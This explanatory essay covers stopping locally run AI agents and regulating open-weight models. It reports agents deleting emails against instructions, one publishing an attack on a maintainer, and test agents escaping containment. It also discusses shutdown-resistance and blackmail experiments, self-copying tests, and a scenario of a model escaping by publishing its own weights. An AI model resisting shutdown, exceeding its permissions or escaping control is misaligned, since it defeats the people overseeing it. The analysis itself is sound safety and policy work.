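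The developer therefore has to test before release what an attacker could do to the model afterwards. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss, assuming a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing. They reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while keeping its general abilities, then trained it to maximize its ability in biology and computer security. The altered model was weaker overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tested a version that an attacker might build. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

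Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and found that on most of the biology tests, at least one scored about as well. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger. The availability of comparable models also limits what a careful developer can achieve alone. If one company leaves dangerous material out of its model and another publishes an equally capable model that includes it, an attacker can use the second model.

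## Stopping a locally run system that misbehaves

Retraining or replacing a faulty model takes time, so an operator whose agent is deleting files or sending messages has to stop it first. The operator's options, from least to most drastic, are to interrupt the task, end the process, revoke the agent's credentials, cut the network connection, switch off the machine or delete the model's files.

### Six ways to stop an agent

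| Means | What it ends | What can continue or come back |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the task | The current task, if the agent's program acts on the request | Later tasks, scheduled jobs and all other processes |
| End the process | The agent's program | Programs it started separately; the computer may also start the agent again |
| Revoke credentials | Access to the services that issued them | Local work, access through other keys and sometimes sessions that are already open |
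| Cut the network | All contact between the machine and the outside world | Work on local files, and jobs on other machines |
| Switch off the machine | Everything running on it | Files on the disk, programs that start with the machine, and jobs elsewhere |
| Delete the files | The agent's memory, settings and workspace, and the local weights | Backups and copies on other machines |

Interrupting the agent is the least reliable way to stop it because it may depend on how the agent handles the interruption. If the operator types "stop" into a chat window, the message reaches the agent's program as more text. The program may hold it in a queue until the current step ends, or pass it to the model, which may not follow it. Ending the process doesn't involve the model. An ordinary request to close gives a program time to save its work, but a badly written program may not respond to it. A program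 cannot block a forced kill by the operating system.

The inference engine and the agent's program usually run as separate processes, so the operator also has to end the right one. Stopping the engine prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but a script it has already started, such as one that deletes 5,000 files, may run to the end. Running the agent and everything it starts inside one virtual machine is safer, because the operator can then stop them all at once.

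Cutting the network prevents an agent from getting instructions from a hosted model, but an agent with a local model can keep editing files. It can also put messages in an outbox, which the mail program sends once the connection returns.

The harm an agent does before it stops depends on how quickly it works and how long the operator takes:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to reach the control + seconds for it to take effect)

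An agent that deletes two emails a second will delete 240 if its owner takes 30 seconds to notice and 90 seconds to reach the computer. If the owner can instead stop it from a phone 10 seconds after noticing, it will delete 80.

### Restarts, memory files and faulty backups

An agent may start again after the operator has stopped it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines always-on agents by the information they keep between sessions, whether or not they run continuously. This information includes credentials, unfinished tasks and triggers (conditions that cause an agent to act without a new request).

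Schedules commonly restart agents that have been stopped. If an agent checks a mailbox every hour and the operator ends its process at 9:20, the computer starts it again at 10:00, and the agent reads its task list and continues. The operator therefore also has to remove the schedule and any entry that starts the agent when the machine starts, then check after 10:00 that the agent has stayed off. An agent that can create its own schedules may have added some the operator doesn't know about. It may also have started a job on a rented server or scheduled a message through a mail service for Monday morning, both of which can run while the home computer is off.

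Memory files can bring back the behaviour that led the operator to stop the agent. Ending a run clears the context, but if the agent wrote "the owner has approved all deletions" in its notes, it will read that line again at the next start. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory during one session that takes effect much later. Deleting the original note may not be enough, since the agent may have copied its content into a summary.

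Backups can restore a fault along with the data. If the operator makes a backup every night and keeps a fixed number of them, then

clean backups left = backups kept − backups made since the fault appeared

If the operator keeps 14 nightly backups and a bad line entered the memory file ten nights ago, four of the backups are clean. Once the line has been there for 14 nights, none are. Restoring last night's backup would recover the customer files the agent damaged today, but it would also restore the bad line. The operator can avoid this by taking the customer files from the latest backup and either taking the memory file from a clean backup or starting with an empty memory. Few agents make this easy. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the work they surveyed.

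### An agent that its owner could not stop by phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. OpenClaw is an open-source program that gives a language model access to a person's files and accounts. Yue asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting emails without asking. According to posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

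IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue later told the agent it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". The article says thousands of messages vanished, while Windows Central says hundreds.

The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's program shortens the earlier conversation to make room in the context. Compaction removed her instruction to wait for approval from the context. This is her own diagnosis, and she was not sure it was complete. She had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

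Only Yue was in a position to stop the agent quickly, and doing so took as long as she needed to reach the keyboard. She might have stopped it sooner by revoking its access to her email account, which mail services often let people do from a phone. Neither article reports that she tried this. If the agent was using a hosted model, the provider could also have cut it off, but only if it had recognised within minutes that Yue did not want these deletions.

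After the incident, the agent added a rule to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A rule in a file may last longer than one in a conversation because the agent can reread it each time it starts, but it works only if the model follows it. A key that allows the agent to read mail but not delete it would be more reliable, because the mail service would refuse the deletion whatever the model did.

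### An agent with an unknown operator

Another OpenClaw agent, using the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a code change earlier that month to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. Willison (2026) drew attention to the case on 12 February, when nobody knew who was running the agent.

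In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public GitHub records. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours after it started and kept working for another 51 hours. It later published an apology, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

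The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder, and claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before publication. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes telling the agent to create and manage its own scheduled reminders for finding projects, writing code and answering comments. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The statement came six days after the attack.

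Shambaugh cannot verify this account. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. In all three cases, the operator could have ended the run at any point.

Everyone else had less power over the agent:

- GitHub could have suspended the account, which the agent used for its code, its comments and its blog. The agent's program would have kept running and might have opened another account.
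- The company that rented out the agent's server could have switched it off, if someone had told the company which server it was.
- The companies that provided the models could have closed the operator's accounts. But the operator switched between several of them, so none saw everything the agent was doing.
- Shambaugh could reject the code and answer the accusations in public. He could ask the operator to shut the agent down only after the operator had come forward.

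The operator ran the agent's program but used other companies' models and a rented machine. If the operator had used an open-weight model on a home computer, no model or server company would have been involved. GitHub would have been the outsider best placed to act quickly, but it controlled only activity on GitHub.

The operator eventually deleted the agent's virtual machine and the server it ran on. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a message on the agent's profile that described the agent's internal structure as unrecoverable. The deletion stopped the agent, but it probably also destroyed the best evidence of what had happened. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the line "Don't stand down". Shambaugh had asked for the file's history because earlier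 versions might have shown who added such lines. Switching off the machine and keeping a snapshot would have stopped the agent just as well.

### OpenAI's containment of its own agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own network. By the next day it had stopped the tests, removed accounts the agents had created and restricted the agents' network access. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using the internal family of models that was mainly responsible, and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.

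OpenAI could do this because it ran the agents and controlled the computers that held the weights. Even so, it found another version from the same family on 29 July and had to shut that down separately. If the agents had been using downloaded copies on thousands of private computers, OpenAI could not have ended their processes or locked their weights.

Central control did not guarantee a quick response, however, because OpenAI did not recognise in time that it needed to use it. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop it. The alert that led OpenAI to act came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. Yue, by contrast, noticed her agent's mistake at once and needed only to reach the computer.

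### Whether models obstruct being switched off

A model may also interfere with an operator's attempt to shut it down. Philosophers argue that a model whose only aim is to finish a task has a reason to keep running, whatever the task is, because it cannot finish if it is switched off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a formal version of this argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g, or interfere with it and reduce that probability to f. If finishing the task is worth 1 to the agent and being shut down is worth 0, then

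value of leaving the button alone = 1 − g

value of interfering = 1 − f

Since f is smaller than g, interfering is always worth more. With g = 0.5 and f = 0.1, interfering is worth 0.9 and not interfering is worth 0.5. But the proof assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button. It would not apply to a model that training had made unwilling to tamper, even if that meant leaving a task unfinished. Thorstad adds that agents may have several goals, including respect for what people want, which could outweigh staying switched on.

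Thorstad considers an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive test so far. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message warning that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

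OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. The researchers then added instructions to allow it.

| Added instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the current task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Thorstad does not find the original result surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later tested three leading models with clearer instructions. The resistance disappeared when the instructions explained that the models should shut themselves down by continuing to request problems, and also when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

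Thorstad also objects that the experiment involved one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained after the added instructions came from Grok 4. He accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but sees little evidence that they would do so when the result would be a catastrophe. That reading is reasonable, but the results are less reassuring for an operator at home, whose smaller worry is whether an agent will stop when told to. The models complied when they had a clear instruction in their context, but compaction can remove such an instruction, as it did with Yue's.

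In another well-known test, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. As in the mathematics experiment, the setting was artificial and nobody was harmed.

All the models Thorstad names in these two tests were hosted, so the results may not apply to open-weight models. Even a good result for an open-weight model would cover only the version the researchers tested. An operator may run a retrained version, or add a line like the one in MJ Rathbun's personality file.

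The mathematics experiment also used a shutdown script that depended on the model's next step, whereas an operator can force the process to stop or switch off the power without relying on that step. An agent could interfere with these methods only if it had enough control over the machine, for example by changing which programs start automatically. Administrator rights, which some OpenClaw users grant their agents, provide that control. Running the agent from a restricted user account prevents it from interfering with the stop command or changing the start-up settings.

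### Tests of self-copying

If an agent could set up a working copy of itself on another machine, stopping it on the first machine would not stop the copy. Tests in controlled settings suggest that models are getting much better at this. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on some of the required capabilities rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

Completing the whole process is harder than succeeding at any one step. If copying took four independent steps and an agent had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). With a 5% chance at each step, it would succeed about once in 160,000 attempts. Moderate progress on each step can therefore take copying from practically impossible to fairly common. Real computer networks may also have defences that a test leaves out.

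*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the complete copying process. It counted an attempt as successful only if the copied model and its agent program were both running and answered new requests. Each system had ten attempts. That is enough to show that copying is possible but not to rule it out, because a system that failed all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

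A test like this suits open-weight models because the agent can reach the weights. A hosted model would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards. One more copy of public weights changes little by itself, but it matters more if the copy also has the agent's memory and credentials and runs where the operator does not know to look.

In these ten-attempt trials, copying was the assigned task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which the agent manages an online service and nobody asks it to copy anything. The researchers put the service under heavy load or limit its resources, then see whether the agent decides to copy itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses similar tasks and records how far the agent gets, from noticing the problem to checking that the copies have solved it.

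These tests are more realistic, but their results are harder to interpret. Administrators often set up online services to start extra copies when demand rises, so an agent that does the same may be doing its job too broadly rather than trying to escape control. Either way, the operator would have to find and stop every copy to stop the agent.

### Willing, absent and missing operators

An operator can almost always stop a local agent by cutting the machine's power, as long as the agent runs only on that machine. Preparation mostly affects how much the agent does before it is stopped. The operator can set up a way to end the process remotely and test it before giving the agent access to anything valuable. Yue had tested her agent's work on a small inbox for weeks, but she still had no working way to stop it from her phone.

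An agent is harder to stop when its operator is absent. Someone might start an agent and forget about it, fall ill, or ignore complaints, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for six days. If the agent is on a rented server, the hosting company will eventually switch it off when payments stop. On a home computer, it may run until the hardware fails. Outsiders can close the agent's accounts one service at a time, but to stop the program itself they have to find the machine or the person responsible for it, even with a legal order.

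Operators can limit this danger in advance with credentials that expire. If an agent's access keys last 24 hours and the operator has to renew them by hand, an abandoned agent loses access within a day. With keys that lasted a week, MJ Rathbun could have continued for all six days. But with short-lived keys, an honest operator who misses a renewal also loses the service.

An agent might also have no operator at all. It would have to run on a machine whose owner did not know about it, or on one it rented with money it had earned or stolen. None of the incidents described here involved such an agent. Leftover copies could in principle be very hard to eliminate, because the agent could make new ones faster than people found the old ones.

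The main argument against this danger is that the strongest models need too much hardware to hide. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 of Nvidia's B300 processors. Few data centres could run it, and their owners would notice if an unknown program took over equipment worth millions of dollars. Renting just eight processors would cost about $23,000 a month, even at $4 per processor-hour. To earn that money honestly, the agent would have to compete for work with companies that run equally good or better models.

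This argument is much weaker for small models. A gaming computer can run a model with a 21 GB file. If it draws 400 watts continuously, it uses 288 kWh a month, which the owner of a neglected machine might overlook. A small model is less likely to be able to break into new machines or earn money, but that will probably change. If models for a single gaming card stay 6 to 12 months behind the best ones, a home computer could, in about a year, run a model with skills that now require a powerful server.

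Goedecke suggests a way for a hosted model to avoid the cost of hardware. It could obtain its own weights, which he thinks would probably be the hardest part, and publish them under the name of an invented company. Commercial hosts compete to offer strong new open-weight models, so they would run it on their own processors and their customers would pay for the computing. Goedecke expects that if one country banned the model, a host in another would still offer it.

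There is no evidence that a model has done this, and the result would differ from a single escaped agent. The published model would not remember its escape, as Goedecke acknowledges, and its copies would have no shared plan unless they developed one. Each copy would be run by a hosting company that could end its processes within minutes. But the companies would first have to learn where the model came from, and then agree to give up a product their customers were paying for.

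## What the law can require, and the dispute over releasing weights

An order to stop a model works only if the person who receives it can carry it out. Most AI laws place duties on the developer, who cannot control copies that people have downloaded. Operators control those copies, but there may be thousands of operators, the authorities may not know who they are, and some have no duties under these laws. Governments and researchers therefore disagree about whether to restrict in advance which weights a developer may publish.

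### Recall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the products that people build with them. The European Commission enforces the rules on models. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider, usually the developer, restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is only a request, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. The same applies to foreign companies that place their models on the EU market.

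The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but the Act does not define recall for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market. Recalling it means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use.

If these definitions also apply to models, a developer can withdraw a model in minutes by deleting the download page. A recall is defined by its aim, not its success, so a developer that published a notice asking everyone to delete the file might have carried out a recall even if nobody did. The Commission could reply that a measure with no prospect of success is not a serious attempt, and the text does not settle the matter.

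Article 93 also covers only providers. A volunteer who runs a mirror did not develop the model, and may not be a distributor either, because the Act defines a distributor as someone who supplies an AI system and weights alone may not count as one. The volunteer could stop downloads from the mirror at once, but the Commission cannot use Article 93 to require it.

### Stop buttons and corrective action

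The Act places heavier duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. It must then stop in a safe state. An agent that pays invoices, for example, might have to finish and record the current payment before stopping, so that nobody pays the same invoice twice.

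If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

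These duties suit local systems well, because a deployer can always switch off its own machine. The duty to keep logs for at least six months is harder to enforce, because the operator can restore an old copy of the log.

The definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so a person who runs an agent at home as a hobby has none of these duties, even if the agent causes harm. An employer that builds its own recruitment tool from downloaded weights and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it must design the stop button and train someone to use it.

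The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, amended the Act. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

### The open-source exemptions

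The Act exempts some open-source developers from paperwork. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes the rule that the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules. An employer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk duties by choosing free software.

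A separate exemption covers models whose developers publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. OpenMined adds that, under the Commission's guidance, the developer must not make money from the release. A developer that meets these conditions does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

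The exemption also frees developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. When something goes wrong, this may matter more than the exemption from paperwork, because the Commission may have no one in the EU to press for an answer.

Models that pose a "systemic risk" do not qualify. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can contest this. A common estimate is

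training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations to train, less than 4% of the threshold. With 100 billion parameters per token, training would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above it. Models that fit on a laptop therefore usually stay below the threshold, and their copies are also the hardest to find. The Commission can still designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

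### A flaw in 5,000 copies

Suppose a developer publishes a model that is below the threshold and qualifies for the exemption. Researchers then discover that hiding a certain phrase in a document makes the model praise that document. Of the 5,000 copies in the EU, employers run 300 inside one company's recruitment software, other businesses use 1,700 to summarise documents, and private individuals have 3,000. A job applicant who knows the phrase can get to the top of an employer's list.

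| Party | Duty under the AI Act | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must withdraw or recall the model if the Commission asks | Can delete the download page and publish a repair, but cannot reach the 5,000 copies |
| Recruitment-software company | From December 2027, must correct, withdraw, disable or recall its product and inform the employers | Knows its customers; can disable their copies itself only if the product has a remote switch |
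| 300 employers | From December 2027, must suspend use if they have reason to see a risk | Can stop the software at once |
| Other businesses | No general duty to suspend use | Can stop using the model, but may never hear of the flaw |
| Private individuals | No duties as deployers | Can delete their copies, but may never hear of the flaw |
| People who publish mirrors or derivatives | Usually none as model providers | Can remove their own uploads |

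From December 2027, the duty to suspend use will cover 300 of the 5,000 copies, or 6%. Until then it covers none, so the Act puts most of the pressure on the developer, who is least able to reach the copies. A company that publishes a retrained version of the model does not automatically take over the developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model become its providers only in exceptional cases.

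National authorities can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the rules, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 79*. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system on its national market. But the authority first has to find out which companies use the flawed model, and no register lists private users.

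For this flaw, 6% may be enough. The flaw harms people mainly when an employer relies on the ranking, and the Act will cover the copies used that way. A private individual who gets an overly kind summary of a short story loses very little. If the model instead gave reliable help with making a biological weapon, the private copies would matter most, and nothing in the Act could bring them back.

### California's "full shutdown"

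California came closer than the EU to legally requiring an off switch. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

The final text defined this as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". Copies that other people had downloaded were outside the definition, so a developer of open weights could have met the duty by switching off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running.

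The bill dealt with open weights mainly before release. It would have barred developers from publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Large data centres would also have needed the ability to shut down the computers of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. A shutdown could have stopped a downloaded model running on a large rented cluster, but not one running on a home computer.

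Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it judged models by size and cost, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored the settings in which people used models. Both objections are relevant to local models, which are usually small and can do tasks as different as summarising recipes and running a company's accounts.

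California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage risks, as Zhang notes, but does not require a shutdown capability. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer can easily report incidents on its own servers, but it learns of an accident with a downloaded copy only if somebody tells it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports, which are due within 72 hours.

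### Federal policy and China's rules

The US government has no general power to license new models. OpenMined reports that a June 2026 executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licences. The order set up classified tests of the most capable models' hacking abilities and a voluntary review before release. Within weeks, the government used the review to delay models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The review apparently leaves out open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, written in August, MacCarthy (2026) attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which were responding to officials' suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models. The government has published little about the programme, so its exact scope is uncertain. If MacCarthy is right, officials examine only the models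 that a company could still switch off.

This fits an older American policy of encouraging open models. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency recommended that the government monitor open weights without restricting them, and the administration's 2025 AI plan treated them as a source of international influence. In 2026, however, the administration was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. Such limits could stop American companies from using these models openly, but would have much less effect on private copies.

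China's main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, whether the model behind them is open or closed. A company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights has to comply, and officials can order it to filter answers or close the service. A foreign operator can take the same model and remove its restrictions. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its most capable systems, which could affect future releases but not the weights already abroad.

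Zhang finds that government bodies in Britain and the United States recognise a ban on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear procedure exists for deciding when to use it. The proposals below differ mainly on what that procedure should be.

### What people gain from local copies

Any restriction has to be weighed against what people do with local models. In an often-cited example from July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse attack logs with commercial models after OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the company's systems. According to OpenMined, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained malicious commands and exploit code. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

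Hugging Face said the safeguards could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Its business depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicise the episode. But the explanation is plausible, since both might paste in the same text.

OpenMined proposes a remedy that does not need open weights, and is developing technology for it. A security team could send the provider verifiable evidence of its identity and the source of the logs, and the provider could make a narrow exception. The provider would have to set up the arrangement before an attack, and could still refuse.

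Local models also help with privacy. A clinic can summarise patients' records on its own server without sending them to another company. This protects only the data that stays on the server. If the clinic's agent searches the web, its queries may reveal a patient's illness to a search company.

Another benefit is that a hospital with its own copy can keep using the model if the provider retires it or a government orders a suspension, as happened to two of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026. The hospital still needs working hardware and someone to maintain it.

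Released weights let researchers alter a model and repeat an experiment years later. Toh and Jain, who want to restrict the most capable open models, accept that local control allows independent audits and helps people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.

The economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models in particular. They cite a count of almost 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, but the count does not show how many were useful.

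### Barring open release above a capability level

Toh and Jain propose dividing AI systems into three tiers. Systems for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them anonymously. Systems for research and development would require users to provide more identification for more capable systems, and some would have open weights. The most capable systems would be available only to approved organisations through a controlled service, which would keep records and could withdraw access.

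An independent body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, area of use, and declared purpose and safety record, and give it a tier from 1 to 3 on each. The highest number decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, area of use, purpose and safety)

Suppose a company offers a tutoring agent for schools. Its purpose and area of use are in tier 1 and its capability is in tier 2, but its autonomy is in tier 3 because it can work for long periods and send messages without asking. The agent as a whole therefore belongs in tier 3, and the company cannot publish its weights.

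The main argument for the scheme is that a safety test covers only the model the developer submitted. Anyone can alter an open-weight model afterwards, and nobody has to test the result before using it.

The autonomy rating is hard to assign because an agent's autonomy depends largely on the program around the model. The company could publish the tutoring model without its agent program and receive a lower tier, and a user could then connect it to a different program in an afternoon. To account for this, an assessor would have to consider every agent people might reasonably build, which could push many ordinary models into a higher tier.

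Critics of a ban also argue that it would not keep the weights from the people it aims to stop. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway, and claim only that their scheme would make the spread of the most capable models rarer and more expensive.

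MacCarthy defends bans more strongly. He wants the government to test both open and closed models and outlaw those that fail. Most people get weights from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from a cloud company, and American law can reach both. He argues that a ban, like gun and copyright laws, would reduce harm even if it didn't stop every offender. A banned model would move to the darker parts of the internet, where ordinary businesses would not look for it.

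This reply is convincing for a model that needs a powerful server, since its operator has to buy or rent one from somebody. It is weaker for a model small enough to run at home. The comparison with guns also fails for a harm that a single copy could enable, such as a biological attack.

A ban also has to account for progress in AI. If the threshold stays fixed, models that fit on a home computer will eventually cross it, and authorities would have to police laptops. If it rises with the best hosted models, people will be able to download models with today's restricted abilities after a delay. The delay might still be worth having if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software.

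MacCarthy accepts that computers and companies abroad are the real problem, and recommends cooperation with China on narrow, technical dangers. He thinks the United States could offer access to its market in return for compliance with safety rules. That may persuade a company that earns money from American customers, but an anonymous group that publishes weights for free would have little reason to comply.

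### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues would allow open release when a developer has credible evidence that it can control the risks, and restrict it otherwise. They argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, since a dangerous model might already be widespread by the time anyone noticed. They also point out that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent with little testing. A common standard would stop companies from gaining an advantage by being careless.

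In a staged release, such as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, customers can use the model on the developer's servers before the developer publishes the weights. Until then, the developer can correct mistakes or cancel publication.

Tests before publication have to cover altered versions of the model. Toh and Jain would allow only the narrowest access to a model whose safeguards are easy to remove, or move it up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Applied strictly, this would block nearly every capable open model, since tamper-resistant training has repeatedly failed. It seems more useful to remove the safeguards and measure what the altered model can do, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss, because a model that remains harmless without its safeguards does not need them.

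But tests cannot provide all the confidence this approach requires. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing, it was unable to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

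Supporters of staging can reply that they do not need proof of safety. A government could ask whether the altered model adds anything to what people can already do with other models and a search engine. Staging also gives thousands of users time to find faults while the developer can still act on them. But people using the hosted model cannot retrain it, so they will mostly find faults in its ordinary behaviour. A small group of testers with full access has to find the dangers that appear only after someone alters the weights.

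### Rules for products and uses

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in his essay *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers control training, testing and release. Websites that distribute weights control what they show about a file's origin and whether they check it for tampering. Companies that build products decide what an agent can access and which actions need a person's approval. He holds users responsible for deliberate misuse.

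He compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Each rule applies to someone who can still prevent an accident. For AI agents, this reasoning favours controls such as restricted permissions, logs and rollback, which work whichever model the agent uses.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence on two points:

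1. The release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools.
2. Blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and would not just send people to another country or website.

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary product failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that level, though he thought one eventually would.

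He regards irreversibility as the best argument against his own view, since release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. Waiting for clear evidence is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but much riskier for released weights because they can't be recalled. He answers that the first condition lets a government act in that case. But the government would have to find the evidence before release, when it may have seen only the developer's own tests.

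The second condition could also defeat the first when several countries have similar models. Suppose developers in five countries each have an equally dangerous model ready. Each government can correctly say that blocking its own developer would achieve little, because people could download one of the other four. All five models are then published, although the danger would have been much smaller if the governments had acted together. Governments applying the test therefore need to consider what a joint restriction would achieve, at least where they could agree on one.

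Product rules work well when a company sells an agent, because the company wants to stay in business. They work less well when someone downloads a model, builds an agent and runs it at home, because that person can leave out every safeguard Buytaert lists. The law can punish misuse afterwards, but regulators have no product to inspect beforehand.

### Local copies as protection

Others value local models because no company or foreign government can switch them off remotely. Buytaert argues that a country's digital independence depends on who controls its software rather than where it was made. OpenMined cites reports that American pressure to delay hosted models has led some developers towards open weights, because no provider can be forced to withdraw them.

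The same protection is available to criminals. A developer cannot let a hospital keep running its copy despite an unjust foreign order without also letting a fraudster keep running one despite a lawful order.

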